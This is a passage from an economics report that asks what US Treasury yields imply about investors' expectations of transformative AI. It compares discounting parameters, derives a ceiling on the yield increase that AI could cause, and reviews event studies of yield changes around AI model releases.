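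Christensen and Rudebusch note that a real yield also contains a term premium, which pays investors for the risk of tying up their money, and a liquidity premium, which pays them for holding a bond that is harder to sell. They use models to remove both and estimate what investors expect short-term real rates to be five to ten years ahead. Because of these premiums, the yield can differ from the rate in the Ramsey rule by more than a percentage point in either direction. The US 30-year yield rose by more than 1.6 points between March and December 2022, and the Federal Reserve's fight against inflation explains this better than a change in growth expectations does. If only growth expectations had changed, investors would have had to decide within nine months that consumption in 2052 would be more than 60% higher than they had thought.

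So a forecaster can't use the formula to detect a one-point change in expected growth, but could use it to detect a change of 28 points, which is much larger than any of these distortions. Many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about a point since 2020, and Christensen and Rudebusch find that news about AI doesn't account for the rise. Even if AI explained all of it, the rise would imply only about one extra point of expected yearly growth at η = 1. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview from 31 March 2026, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations hadn't shown up in interest rates.

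### Pairs that agree at 2% and disagree at 30%

The split between δ and η hardly affected climate policy in a world growing at about 2%. For AI it matters a great deal, because growth changes so much:

| δ | η | r at 2% growth | r at 30% growth | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1 | 5.5% | 33.5% | 28 points |
| 1.5% | 2 | 5.5% | 61.5% | 56 points |
| 0.1% | 2.7 | 5.5% | 81.1% | 75.6 points |

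The increase is 28 × η, and δ doesn't affect it because the same δ appears in both rates. Economists who disagree over whether δ should be 0.1% or 1.5% would calculate the same increase if they used the same η. Dasgupta, who accepted Stern's δ but wanted an η of 2 to 3, would calculate an increase two to three times Stern's.

These pairs match the 5.5% return on capital. To match a safe bond yield of 2.5% at 2% growth instead, a forecaster would need pairs that satisfy δ + 2η = 2.5, with δ in percentage points. Since δ is unlikely to be negative, η could be at most 1.25. At 30% growth, the rate would be 37.5% with that η and 16.5% with η = 0.5. Matching the safe yield therefore narrows the disagreement, but it assumes that only growth and impatience affect the yield.

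The size of the increase in yields hardly matters for testing whether investors are certain of explosive growth, because even a 14-point rise would be obvious. It matters much more if investors think AI might arrive, because a small rise in yields could then mean either a small chance of a large increase or a larger chance of a small one.

### Why the same error does less damage here

In climate policy, the effect of a mistake in δ grows with the time horizon. If δ is one percentage point too high, damage a century from now gets 2.7 times less weight than it should, and damage two centuries from now gets 7.4 times less. A bond yield is a rate per year, so the same mistake lowers the estimate of annual growth by 1/η percentage points, whether the bond lasts ten years or thirty.

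The next table starts from δ = 1% and η = 1 and changes one parameter at a time. The climate column assumes 2% growth, and the AI column assumes a yield of 2.5%.

| | $1 of climate damage in 100 years, valued today | Growth inferred from the yield |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 1%, η = 1 | 5.0 cents | 1.5% |
| δ = 0 | 13.5 cents | 2.5% |
| δ = 2% | 1.8 cents | 0.5% |
| η = 0.5 | 13.5 cents | 3.0% |
| η = 2 | 0.7 cents | 0.75% |

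The estimates of growth also vary a lot in proportion, from 0.5% to 3%. The variation in the climate estimates matters more because any change in the value of future damage changes the carbon price a government should set. The growth estimates in every row are far below 30%, so they all imply that investors are not certain of 30% growth.

This reassurance doesn't extend to extinction. The risk of extinction is part of δ, so a mistake about the rest of δ causes a mistake of the same size about the risk. Suppose the yield is 2.5%, η = 1, and investors expect 1.5% growth, which leaves 1% for δ. If investors are impatient at 1% a year, they see no risk of extinction. If they have no impatience, they expect a 1% chance of extinction every year, or 26% within thirty years. So we can't tell from low yields whether investors are unworried about AI or think it has a one in four chance of killing everyone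 by the 2050s. Low yields do rule out a belief that humanity is very likely to die out soon, since a 50% chance of extinction within ten years would add about seven points to a ten-year yield.

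## What do bond yields imply about AI under each side's parameters?

Nobody knows when AI will arrive, so the 2023 essay by Chow and colleagues also contains a model that drops the assumption, used so far, that investors do. In this model, AI might arrive in any year. The yearly chances, taken from Cotra's forecast and slightly smoothed, are 2% until 2030, 3% through 2036, and 4% through 2052. AI kills everybody in 15% of arrivals, a figure taken from estimates published by the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund. In the other 85%, growth jumps to 30% a year. Until AI arrives, the economy grows at 1.8% a year. As before, δ is 1% and η is 1.

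If investors see no chance of transformative AI, the model gives a baseline real rate of 2.8% at every horizon. With Cotra's probabilities, the 30-year rate is 5.9%, so expecting AI adds about three percentage points (the AI increment). Cotra put the chance of arrival by 2043 at about 45%. A 20% chance by that date adds 1.1 points, and a 10% chance adds 0.5. When the paper was written, the actual 30-year yield was 1.6%, and the paper concluded that investors were not expecting AI as early as Cotra was.

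They also changed the share of arrivals that are fatal, which made surprisingly little difference. The 30-year rate is 5.8% with no fatal arrivals and 6.3% with only fatal ones. In another check, they gave the economy a 20% chance of falling into permanent stagnation by 2053, which ought to make people save more. Cotra's probabilities still added 2.1 percentage points to the rate.

### Pricing a bond when nobody knows the date

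The calculations from here on are original to this report unless credited to another source. They use continuous compounding and treat each bond as a single payment at maturity.

Take an inflation-linked bond that pays one unit of consumption in T years. Its value to a buyer depends on how much she will need that unit when it comes, and she has to average over everything that might happen in the meantime:

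price = e^(−δT) × average of (c_T/c₀)^(−η)

Here c₀ is consumption now, c_T is consumption in T years, and the average weights each possible future by its probability. A future in which everyone is dead counts as zero, because nobody is there to use the payment. The average therefore accounts for the risk of extinction from AI, and δ covers only impatience and other risks.

Suppose there is an even chance that AI arrives harmlessly in exactly twenty years and an even chance that it never arrives. Let η = 1 and δ = 1%, and consider a 30-year bond. Without AI, people end up 1.7 times as rich as today, and a unit of consumption is worth 58% of its value today. With AI, growth is 30% a year for the last ten years, so people end up about 29 times as rich and the unit is worth 3.5%. The two cases average 31%. After also discounting at δ, the bond sells for about 23 cents per dollar repaid, a yield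 of 4.9%.

That yield is 2.1 points above the baseline. If investors were certain that AI would arrive in twenty years, the yield would be 9.4 points above it. An even chance adds much less than half of that because nearly all of the bond's value comes from the future without AI. The larger the boom would be, the less the bond's payment in that boom matters to the investor.

### The ceiling on the AI increment

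Let P be the chance that AI arrives within T years. Dividing the bond's price by what it would cost if AI were impossible leaves two terms, and the AI increment is

−ln[(1 − P) + A]/T

The term 1 − P is the chance of no AI, in which case the bond is worth its usual amount. A covers the futures in which AI arrives and people survive. It adds up the chance of each such future multiplied by the bond's value in it, relative to the bond's value without AI. A can be close to zero, if AI makes people enormously rich or kills them all, but it can't be negative. The increment therefore can't exceed

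−ln(1 − P)/T

This formula also applies to risky corporate bonds. A T-year bond with a probability P of paying nothing must yield −ln(1 − P)/T more than a safe one to pay the same on average. An investor who expects AI to make her payment worthless to her, because she will be either dead or extremely rich, is in the same position as a lender who expects a default.

With Cotra's chances, P is about 63% over thirty years and the ceiling is 3.4 points. A 20% chance of AI by 2043 gives a thirty-year chance of about 31% and a ceiling of 1.2 points, just above the 1.1 that Chow and colleagues found. A 10% chance by 2043 gives a ceiling of 0.6 points, compared with the 0.5 they found. They also tried a 50% chance of AI within five years and the same yearly chance afterwards, which added 13 points in their model, compared with a ceiling of 13.9. For a 50% chance within ten years, they found 6.5 points,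 and the ceiling is 6.9.

The ceiling also explains why the fatal share made so little difference. When every arrival is fatal, A is zero and the increment is at its ceiling. When no arrival is fatal, the boom is so large that A is still small and the increment is close to its ceiling. In both cases, a bond payment thirty years from now is worth little to its holder. So an economist can learn something from the increment about the chance of arrival, but almost nothing about whether investors expect it to go well.

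The formula for the ceiling doesn't include δ, η or the growth rate after arrival, so for a given P the ceiling is the same under Stern's parameters as under Nordhaus's.

### How much curvature matters to the increment

The actual increment does depend on η, through A. The next table uses Cotra's probabilities of AI arriving over the thirty years from 2023, with faster growth beginning the year after it arrives. The first column of results is still based on 30% growth and a 15% chance that AI's arrival is fatal. In the second, growth rises only to 5% and no arrival is fatal.

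| η | AI increment, 30% growth | AI increment, 5% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 1 | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 2 | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |
| Ceiling | 3.4 points | 3.4 points |

At η = 1 the increment is 2.9 percentage points, while Chow and colleagues' rates differ by 3.1. The discrepancy seems to come from timing and compounding conventions. If the boom begins in the year AI arrives and rates are compounded annually, the same calculation gives 2.8% without AI and 5.9% with it, a difference of 3.1 points.

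If growth jumps to 30% at a known date, the interest rate rises by 28 × η points, so quadrupling η quadruples the increase. When the arrival date is uncertain, quadrupling η makes the increase less than a third larger. If AI arrives ten years before the bond pays, the payment is worth 24% of its no-AI value at η = 0.5, 6% at η = 1, and 0.4% at η = 2. The last two values differ by a factor of fifteen, but both are so small that the difference has little effect on the bond's price.

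In the second column, if growth rises only to 5% ten years before the bond pays, the payment keeps 85% of its no-AI value at η = 0.5 and 53% at η = 2, because people who are only somewhat richer still value the payment. The increment roughly triples from η = 0.5 to η = 2.

Growth of 5% falls far short of the definition of transformative AI, but many economists find it more believable. In their November 2023 paper, Chow and colleagues cite a survey of European economists about the effect of AI on world growth over the next decade. About 64% chose an option described as an increase to between 4% and 6%, although many added that they expected a smaller increase, and the remaining 36% expected no change. Detecting a boom of that size from bond yields requires settling the dispute over η first.

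### The baseline moves much further

The yield that investors see is the baseline rate, given by the Ramsey rule at normal growth, plus an increment for the chance of AI. At 1.8% growth, the baseline is 1.9% with Stern's parameters, 2.8% with Chow and colleagues' parameters, and 5.1% with Nordhaus's parameters from 2007. Adding Cotra's chances of AI raises Stern's rate to 4.8% and Nordhaus's to 8.2%. Of the 3.4-point gap between those two rates, 3.2 points come from the baselines and only 0.2 from the increments.

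Choosing Stern's parameters over Nordhaus's changes the predicted yield by about as much as raising the probability of AI from zero to 63%. The choice mainly changes the baseline yield, and the amount that AI adds to it stays almost the same.

Chow and colleagues knew that their 2.8% baseline was too high, since it was 1.2 points above the yield at the time. They attributed this to the model's simplicity, called it a known problem in the literature, and noted that adding precautionary saving would lower the level. They argued that the informative number is the three-point difference between the rates with and without expected AI. That is reasonable for showing that early AI would raise yields a lot. But a forecaster observes only one yield, and has to subtract a baseline to find how much of that yield is due to expected AI.

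### Reading a probability from the yield

Turning the ceiling around gives the lowest chance of arrival that could produce a given yield:

lowest P = 1 − e^(−T × (yield − baseline))

This probability is a lower bound because the calculation assumes that the bond always becomes worthless when AI arrives. If the bond keeps some value, investors must think AI is more likely than this for the yield to be as high.

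Yields have risen a lot since the essay. The St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity* (2026) gives a monthly 30-year real yield of 2.58% for December 2025 and 2.66% for April 2026. By 19 November 2026 the yield had reached 3.24%, according to the Federal Reserve's daily table of market rates, *H.15 Selected Interest Rates* (2026). The next table gives the lowest P for three of these dates. Its last row uses the lowest η in the range that Chow and colleagues cite and sets time preference to zero.

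| | δ | η | Baseline | Lowest P, end of 2022 (1.6%) | Lowest P, April 2026 (2.66%) | Lowest P, 19 November 2026 (3.24%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 1.5% | 2 | 5.1% | −186% | −108% | −75% |
| Nordhaus's third run | 0.1% | 2.7 | 5.0% | −174% | −99% | −68% |
| Chow and colleagues | 1% | 1 | 2.8% | −43% | −4% | 12% |
| Median of the expert survey | 0.5% | 1 | 2.3% | −23% | 10% | 25% |
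| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.9% | −9% | 20% | 33% |
| DICE-2023 | 0.1% | 0.95 | 1.8% | −7% | 22% | 35% |
| Lowest η, no time preference | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9% | 19% | 41% | 50% |

The same bond yield, taken on one day in November, implies at least a one in three chance of transformative AI within thirty years under Stern's parameters, at least a one in eight chance under Chow and colleagues', and no meaningful probability under Nordhaus's. If transformative AI would bring 30% growth but be fatal in 15% of cases, as Chow and colleagues assumed, the implied chances rise to just under 40% under Stern's parameters and about 14% under theirs.

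At the end of 2022 the parameter pairs agreed much better. All but the last gave a baseline above the yield, which left no room for AI, so the essay's conclusion did not depend much on whose parameters one used. Yields have since risen, which has made the parameter dispute matter more. By April 2026 Stern's pair implied a chance of at least 20%, while Chow and colleagues' pair still implied none.

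The last row also changes the conclusion about Cotra's forecast. With η = 0.5 and δ = 0, the baseline is 0.9% and her probabilities add 2.4 points, so the model gives 3.3%, almost exactly the November yield. A forecaster who accepts both values could therefore say that the yield is consistent with a 63% chance of transformative AI within thirty years. Few economists would choose both values, though each is within the range that respectable scholars have defended.

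If the parameters put the baseline rate one percentage point too high or too low, the implied chance of no AI over thirty years is wrong by a factor of e^0.3, about 1.35. Stern's parameters imply a probability of AI of at least 33%. Raising the baseline by a point lowers that minimum to 10%, and cutting it by a point raises it to 50%. The term and liquidity premiums in a real yield can together add up to a point.

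A negative probability means that the bond costs more than it would if AI were impossible. In this model, AI makes people either much richer or dead. Either outcome makes the bond worth less, so no belief about AI could produce such a price. The baseline is therefore probably wrong. Nordhaus's baseline was fitted to the return on capital, so it was unlikely to suit a government bond.

A different model could account for a yield below the baseline. Suppose that Cotra's chances hold and that there is also a 2% chance, taken out of the futures without AI, that AI leaves survivors with a tenth of today's consumption. At η = 1, a bond payment would be worth about 17 times as much to those people as it would without AI, so the increment would fall from 2.9 points to about 1 point. In Maresca's model, according to the paper's abstract as reproduced on Marginal Revolution, AI slightly lowers yields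 at every maturity, even if firms adopt it very quickly. The formula for the lowest P still holds in such cases, but a low yield no longer shows that investors think AI is unlikely.

### Miran and Chinn

Stephen Miran, a former Federal Reserve governor and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, argued in the *Financial Times* that real interest rates were high because rapid growth was coming. The economist Menzie Chinn replied on 9 September 2026 in Econbrowser's *High Real Interest Rates Because of Incipient Rapid Growth?* He reproduced a chart from the 2016 study by James Hamilton and colleagues, one of those that found little relation between real rates and growth, and suggested that it might contradict Miran's claim. Chinn wrote that the link is clear in a simple textbook model but hard to find in the data.

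Miran's inference uses the Ramsey rule in reverse, to derive growth from interest rates, and that growth need not come from AI. At the November yield of 3.24%, Stern's pair of parameters implies steady growth in consumption per person of 3.1% a year, a boom for a rich country and well above the 1.8% that Chow and colleagues treat as normal. Their own pair implies 2.2%, a mild improvement. Nordhaus's pair implies 0.9%, half the normal rate, so someone who held those values should conclude that bond investors expect a slump.

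Chinn's chart isn't conclusive either, because later tests by Chow and colleagues do find a link. But that link appears on average over decades and across countries, so it is a weak guide to one yield in one month. To tell 1.8% growth from 2.2% at η = 1, Miran would need to know the baseline to within half a point.

Miran had also argued for low rates not long before. In September 2025, as a newly appointed governor, he said that the Fed's main rate should be close to 2.5% when it stood at 4.1%, citing a sharp fall in immigration, revenue from tariffs, and an ageing population (Fortune, 2025). Subtracting the Fed's 2% inflation target leaves a real rate of about 0.5%. Christensen and Rudebusch also place him with Warsh among those who think AI will let the Fed hold rates lower. He thus found different accounts of growth and interest rates plausible within a year, though both positions could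 be true if the growth comes late enough to lift 30-year yields while short-term rates stay down.

### Other reasons for a high yield

Even someone who knew the right δ and η would have to ask whether expected growth had moved the yield. In August 2026 the US Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026), written for small investors in these bonds, attributes the high yield to inflation after the war in Iran and heavier borrowing by governments and companies. The same bond had yielded 2.473% when the Treasury first sold it in February, and its price had fallen by about a tenth in six months. Someone who read the 2023 essay and bet against long-term government bonds that February would have made money whether or not any investor had changed their mind about AI.

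Inflation affects yields even on inflation-linked bonds, because central banks raise short-term rates to fight it and investors then demand higher yields on long-term bonds. But it doesn't seem to have changed long-run inflation expectations. On 19 November the ordinary 30-year Treasury yielded 5.40%, only 2.16 points more than the inflation-linked one, and that gap is the yearly compensation investors wanted for inflation.

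The Ramsey rule doesn't include government borrowing. In the standard model with one household, deficits don't affect interest rates because people save in advance for the taxes that will repay the debt. Real people mostly don't, so larger deficits compete with other borrowers for their savings. To estimate this effect, Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in estimates of the long-run real rate over three-day windows around federal budget news. These windows account for about a fifth of the rate's increase since 2020. Christensen and Rudebusch chose their dates generously and regard a fifth as near the upper end. They call the rest of the increase a puzzle.

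Companies' spending on AI may also be raising interest rates, separately from any effect of the growth that AI might bring later. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) cites projections that five large technology companies will invest close to $1 trillion in data centres in 2027, up from $200 billion in 2024. Total private investment in the United States is about $5.5 trillion a year. More demand for funds should raise real rates. Yet Alisdair McKay, an economist at the bank, points out that private investment as a share of GDP has stayed about where it was in 2018, because housebuilding has shrunk while data centres have grown.

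His colleague Cristina Arellano points out that technology accounts for about 15% of American output but only 7% of consumption, and that the long-run real rate depends more on consumption growth, g, than on output growth. A boom in data centres could therefore raise GDP substantially with fairly little effect on the rate that the Ramsey rule describes. Conversely, if companies' demand for funds pushes r up, households have a reason to spend less now and more later, so consumption will grow faster for a while from a lower starting point. The yield would then correctly signal faster growth, but not the kind that interests an AI forecaster.

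### What the ten-year yield rules out

These complications can move a yield by one or two percentage points, enough to obscure the effect of a 20% chance of AI by 2043. A strong belief that AI is coming soon would be easier to detect, and the best place to look for it is a shorter bond. The ten-year real yield was 2.88% on 19 November 2026.

Suppose investors thought there was a 50% chance of transformative AI within ten years, spread evenly, with 30% growth or extinction in the same proportions as before. The ten-year yield would then be:

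| | Baseline | AI increment | Predicted ten-year yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest η, no time preference | 0.9% | 3.2 points | 4.1% |
| Stern | 1.9% | 4.5 points | 6.4% |
| Chow and colleagues | 2.8% | 4.5 points | 7.3% |
| Nordhaus, 2007 | 5.1% | 5.5 points | 10.6% |

All of these are above the actual yield, by 1.2 points in the first row and by 3.5 or more in the others. Under Stern's parameters, investors could hold this belief only if something else were holding the yield down by 3.5 points, at a time when war, deficits and investment were mostly pushing it up. Chow and colleagues wrote in 2023 that markets were "decisively rejecting" AI within ten years, and that still looks right if the claim is about an even chance of it.

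The test is less decisive for smaller chances. The ten-year yield fits a chance of about 1% with Chow and colleagues' pair, 14% with Stern's, and one in three with the most permissive pair, which is too high to count as a rejection. The test also detects only AI that brings explosive growth or extinction. If investors saw an even chance of growth rising to 5% within the next ten years, the yield would rise by about 0.8 percentage points at η = 1. The causes Tipswatch lists could produce a change of that size without AI.

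## Does studying changes in yields avoid the parameter dispute?

A forecaster has to subtract a baseline rate to learn anything about AI from one day's yield, and Stern's and Nordhaus's baselines are more than three percentage points apart. Someone who studies how the yield changes when news about AI arrives doesn't need to know the baseline, because it is the same before and after the news.

To see this in the Ramsey rule, split δ into impatience and the yearly chance of extinction. People's impatience and the curvature of their utility hardly change within a few weeks, which leaves only two things that can move the yield:

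change in r = η × (change in expected g) + (change in yearly extinction risk)

Suppose news raises expected growth from 1.8% to 1.9%. With Stern's parameters the yield rises from 1.9% to 2.0%, and with Nordhaus's from 5.1% to 5.3%. The two changes differ by only a tenth of a point. The effects of term premiums, liquidity premiums and pension fund demand also cancel, provided they stay the same over the weeks studied. But the forecaster has to know when the news arrived and assume that other news affecting bondholders doesn't tend to arrive with it.

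### Thirty model releases

Andrews and Farboodi treated the release of a new AI model as the arrival of news. The July 2026 version of their study covers 30 release dates, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. The models came from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, the four companies that most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes between the answers of competing models.

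For each release, Andrews and Farboodi followed yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before the date to 30 trading days after it. They started before the release because outsiders often see a model before the public does. The research organisation METR, for example, had a version of GPT-4.5 a week before its release. More than half of the releases came in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. They therefore treated each day's change in the yield as the sum of contributions from every release whose window included that day, then added up each release's contributions over its window.

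Yields on both ordinary and inflation-linked Treasury bonds fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks after the release. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Leaks could explain the early start, though three weeks before a product launch is early for a leak.

A release can also disappoint people. To separate good news from bad, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a website where members of the public predict future events, of when somebody will announce the first general AI system. The median forecast moved to an earlier date around the time of 17 releases and to a later date around the time of the other 13. Yields fell clearly only around those 17 releases. The fall surprised Andrews, who had thought any effect would probably be a rise in growth expectations, as he told MIT Sloan for *What the bond market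 has to say about generative AI*, an article on an earlier version of the study with 15 releases.

### Could chance explain the fall?

Thirty releases is a small sample, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose a long-term yield typically moves by 0.06 percentage points in a day. Over a window of 15 trading days on each side of a release, random movements of that size add up to about 0.33 points, and averaging over 30 releases reduces this to 0.06. With 30 days on each side, the average is about 0.085. An average fall of 0.1 points is therefore not much larger than the noise, especially in the longer window, and overlapping windows further reduce the effective number of releases.

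Andrews and Farboodi tested for this in two main ways. First, they replaced the real release dates with random trading days from the same years, 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates produced an equally large change. This works if companies choose their release dates more or less at random within a year. Second, they kept the real dates but shifted the whole series of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. This test still works if one company's release provokes another's, but it needs 199 trading days of data after each release, so they had to drop every release after 7 July 2025.

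The table gives the probability of a change at least as large as the real one if AI releases had no effect on yields. The figures are adjusted because Andrews and Farboodi looked at many bonds. Researchers usually want a probability of 5% or less.

| | Random dates, 15 days each side | Random dates, 30 days each side | Shifted yields, 15 days each side | Shifted yields, 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
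| All 30 releases | 4% | 13% | 8% | 15% |
| 17 releases, forecast moved earlier | 0.7% | 4% | 3% | 12% |
| 13 releases, forecast moved later | 98% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The evidence is fairly strong in the shorter, 15-day window and weak in the longer one. Andrews and Farboodi say that the timing of the fall is a reason to focus on 15 days. A sceptic could answer that this means choosing the window after seeing the result, although earlier versions of the study also used 15 days. Andrews and Farboodi also ranked the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved. For the ten-year inflation-linked bond, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.61 in the shorter window and 0.22 in the longer one.

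The fall doesn't seem to come from a single event, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model. Yields still fell around the good-news releases when Andrews and Farboodi left out any one, two or three dates, though leaving out some combinations made the fall statistically insignificant. The fall also remained, at long maturities, when they controlled for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, and when they drew the random dates from Federal Reserve meetings or inflation reports.

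Yields did not rise around the 13 disappointing releases, which is odd. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases weren't really disappointing. On another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040, the average probability rose by 0.5 points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the other 17. But nearly all of this movement happened in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast stayed above 95% after that and had little room to rise.

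### From a fall in yields to a change in beliefs

To work out what investors might have learned, Andrews and Farboodi looked at forward rates, which are the rates investors lock in today for lending that starts at a future date. They used lending that starts in ten years, and assumed that AI's effect on long-run growth begins after that. In their model, a change in expected growth or in extinction risk moves all these forward rates by the same amount, while a change in uncertainty about growth moves the more distant ones further. The rates fell by about the same amount at every distance, so uncertainty appears to have played little part. The average fall was 0.098 percentage points per release, which gives

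η × (fall in expected growth) + (fall in yearly risk) = 0.098

The risk term covers any event that would make bonds worthless to their owners, whether extinction or a world so rich that nobody needs money.

If the whole fall came from growth expectations, its size depends on η:

| η | Fall in expected yearly growth per release | Total over 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.196 points | 5.9 points |
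| 1 (Stern) | 0.098 points | 2.9 points |
| 2 (Andrews and Farboodi; Nordhaus, 2007) | 0.049 points | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 0.020 points | 0.6 points |

δ has no effect on any of these numbers, so the method does remove half of the parameter dispute. The other half comes back as a tenfold difference between the top row and the bottom. Andrews and Farboodi describe their 2 as a coefficient of risk aversion, although the η to divide by is the one that describes attitudes to time.

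It is hard to believe that the fall in yields reflects slower expected growth once the changes around all the releases are added together. At η = 1, investors who expected 2% growth in 2022 would have come to expect, by the end of 2025, that consumption per person would shrink by 0.9% a year in the long run. At η = 2, they would have come to expect growth of 0.5%. Farboodi suggested to MIT Sloan that investors may expect AI to hold back consumption by displacing workers, but said that she and Andrews had no specific evidence for this.

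The fall in yields could instead come entirely from a lower risk of an extreme outcome. If so, the yearly risk fell by 0.098 percentage points per release whatever η is, or 2.9 points over all 30 releases. A risk can't fall below zero, so in late 2022 investors must have seen a yearly risk of at least 2.9% from the early 2030s onwards. That would have added almost two points to the 30-year yield, which was 1.6% at the time, so the combined contribution of growth, impatience and everything else would have had to be negative.

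The totals assume that beliefs didn't move back between releases, but they may have. *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*, by the bond investor PIMCO, tracks the real interest rate that markets expect five to ten years ahead. That rate fell by a total of about one percentage point over 43 days on which AI companies released important models, but it rose by about two points over all the other days since January 2023. PIMCO didn't report a test of how often 43 random days would show such a fall. Using a Federal Reserve staff model, it also estimated that lower term premiums, which the Ramsey rule doesn't include, explain about half of the fall in long-term yields around releases. If the same share applied to Andrews and Farboodi's 0.098 points, the fall in expected growth at η = 2 would shrink from 0.049 to about 0.025 points per release.

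Andrews and Farboodi can't tell how much of the fall comes from growth and how much from risk, just as climate economists couldn't use r and g to divide a discount rate between δ and η. Every combination that adds up to 0.098 fits equally well. At η = 1, for example, investors could have become more optimistic, with expected growth rising by 0.1 points and the yearly risk falling by 0.198 points. So even if the model is right, the data can't be used to tell whether investors came to expect faster or slower growth.

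One of their tests narrows this down a little. An ordinary Treasury bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day are both worthless if everyone is dead by then, so a change in extinction risk doesn't change the ratio of their prices. Around the releases, ordinary bonds gained value relative to inflation-linked bonds at maturities of nine years or more, so extinction risk can't be the only thing that changed. But lower expected inflation would also raise the ratio, even with no change in expected growth.

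### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, which means that the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to itself. Other companies, such as Meta, Alibaba and Mistral, publish the weights so that anybody can download and modify the model. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated an earlier version of the study with 24 closed releases and 23 open-weight ones. He measured how yields on 30-year bonds changed from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, relative to the trend:

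| | Closed releases | Open-weight releases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Treasury bonds | down 0.13 to 0.18 points | up 0.11 to 0.15 points | 0.27 to 0.30 points |
| Inflation-linked bonds | down 0.07 to 0.10 points | up 0.07 to 0.09 points | 0.15 to 0.18 points |

Björkegren found that the change in yields was close to zero when he pooled all 47 releases. His results don't require investors to have become steadily more pessimistic about growth for three years, which makes the implausible totals less puzzling. The fall in yields around closed releases is the more reliable of his two findings. The rise around open-weight releases was statistically weaker, and in some of his checks he couldn't distinguish it from the trend.

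Open-weight models tend to be less advanced, and many come from Chinese laboratories, so he checked whether these differences explained the gap. He divided the releases by their Arena scores, by their distance from the best model of the day and, for open models, by whether the developer was Chinese. None of these divisions produced a consistent difference, and neither did dividing releases by the direction of the Metaculus forecast, the division that mattered most to Andrews and Farboodi. However, his sample differs from theirs, and his estimates for closed models alone hint at their pattern but are too imprecise to confirm it. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases from Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, good-news releases still lowered yields, but the effect was less statistically significant.

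The technology in open and closed models is similar, so investors may be reacting to who will profit from it or who will need to borrow. Björkegren suggests that open models let many more kinds of firms build their own AI systems, and that these firms might compete for funds and push interest rates up. The cause may also be other events that happened to coincide with the open releases. A different value of η can't produce opposite signs for open and closed releases, because η multiplies the growth term for both.

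### Could good news about growth lower yields?

To explain the event study, several economists have proposed mechanisms by which good news about growth would lower yields.

In Maresca's model, AI moves wealth away from the people who buy safe bonds. Andrews and Farboodi have no data on which households hold bonds, so they can't test this directly. Yields in his model fall only slightly at every maturity, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of a tenth of a percentage point after each of 30 releases. Whether yields rise or fall also depends on the assumptions. In his earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people compete to be wealthy before AI arrives, which raises interest rates.

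Another mechanism relies on saving by the wealthy. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero 2026) models an AI boom that shifts income to owners of capital, who save a large share of it, and their saving eventually lowers the interest rate. But according to the abstract of the current version, the rate rises while optimism is driving investment and is lower only once the economy has built up its capital. This implies short-term real yields should rise first, whereas Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on inflation-linked bonds fell most at short maturities around the good-news releases.

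PIMCO suggests that workers who fear losing their jobs to AI save more as a precaution. Andrews and Farboodi found that uncertainty mattered little, but this is only weak evidence against PIMCO's suggestion because their finding concerns the growth of the whole economy. A worker may worry about her own job even if she is sure that the economy will boom.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Hanno Lustig, Kung and Paron argue that AI makes government debt safer because faster economic growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They cite official budget projections in which productivity growth that is 0.1 percentage points slower for a decade reduces US government revenue by $572 billion and mandatory spending by only $43 billion. They accept that faster growth raises real interest rates, but calculate that the improvement in the government's finances outweighs this. They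 estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would lower ordinary Treasury yields by about 0.7 percentage points if investors fully believed in it.

Bond investors do react to budget news. *Can Treasury Markets Add and Subtract?* (Gomez Cram, Kung and Lustig, 2025) estimates that a lasting increase in the deficit of 1% of GDP raises the ten-year yield by about 0.07 percentage points. To explain a fall of 0.09 points this way, investors would have to expect deficits to be permanently smaller, by more than 1% of GDP, after a typical model release, which seems a lot to infer from one release.

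Other evidence counts against the safer-debt explanation. Part of the fall in yields that Lustig, Kung and Paron predict comes from lower expected inflation, which can't explain why inflation-linked yields fell as well. The price of insurance against a US government default barely moved around the releases. If only government debt had become safer, the gap between corporate and government yields should have widened. It didn't widen around the good-news releases, although AI news may have made the companies look safer too. Congress could also spend the gains. Lustig, Kung and Paron point out that the tax cuts of 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a couple of years. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US*, a Brookings working paper, lists further ways AI could strain the budget, including longer lives that raise spending on the old, support for displaced workers,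 and a shift of income from wages to capital that lowers the average tax rate.

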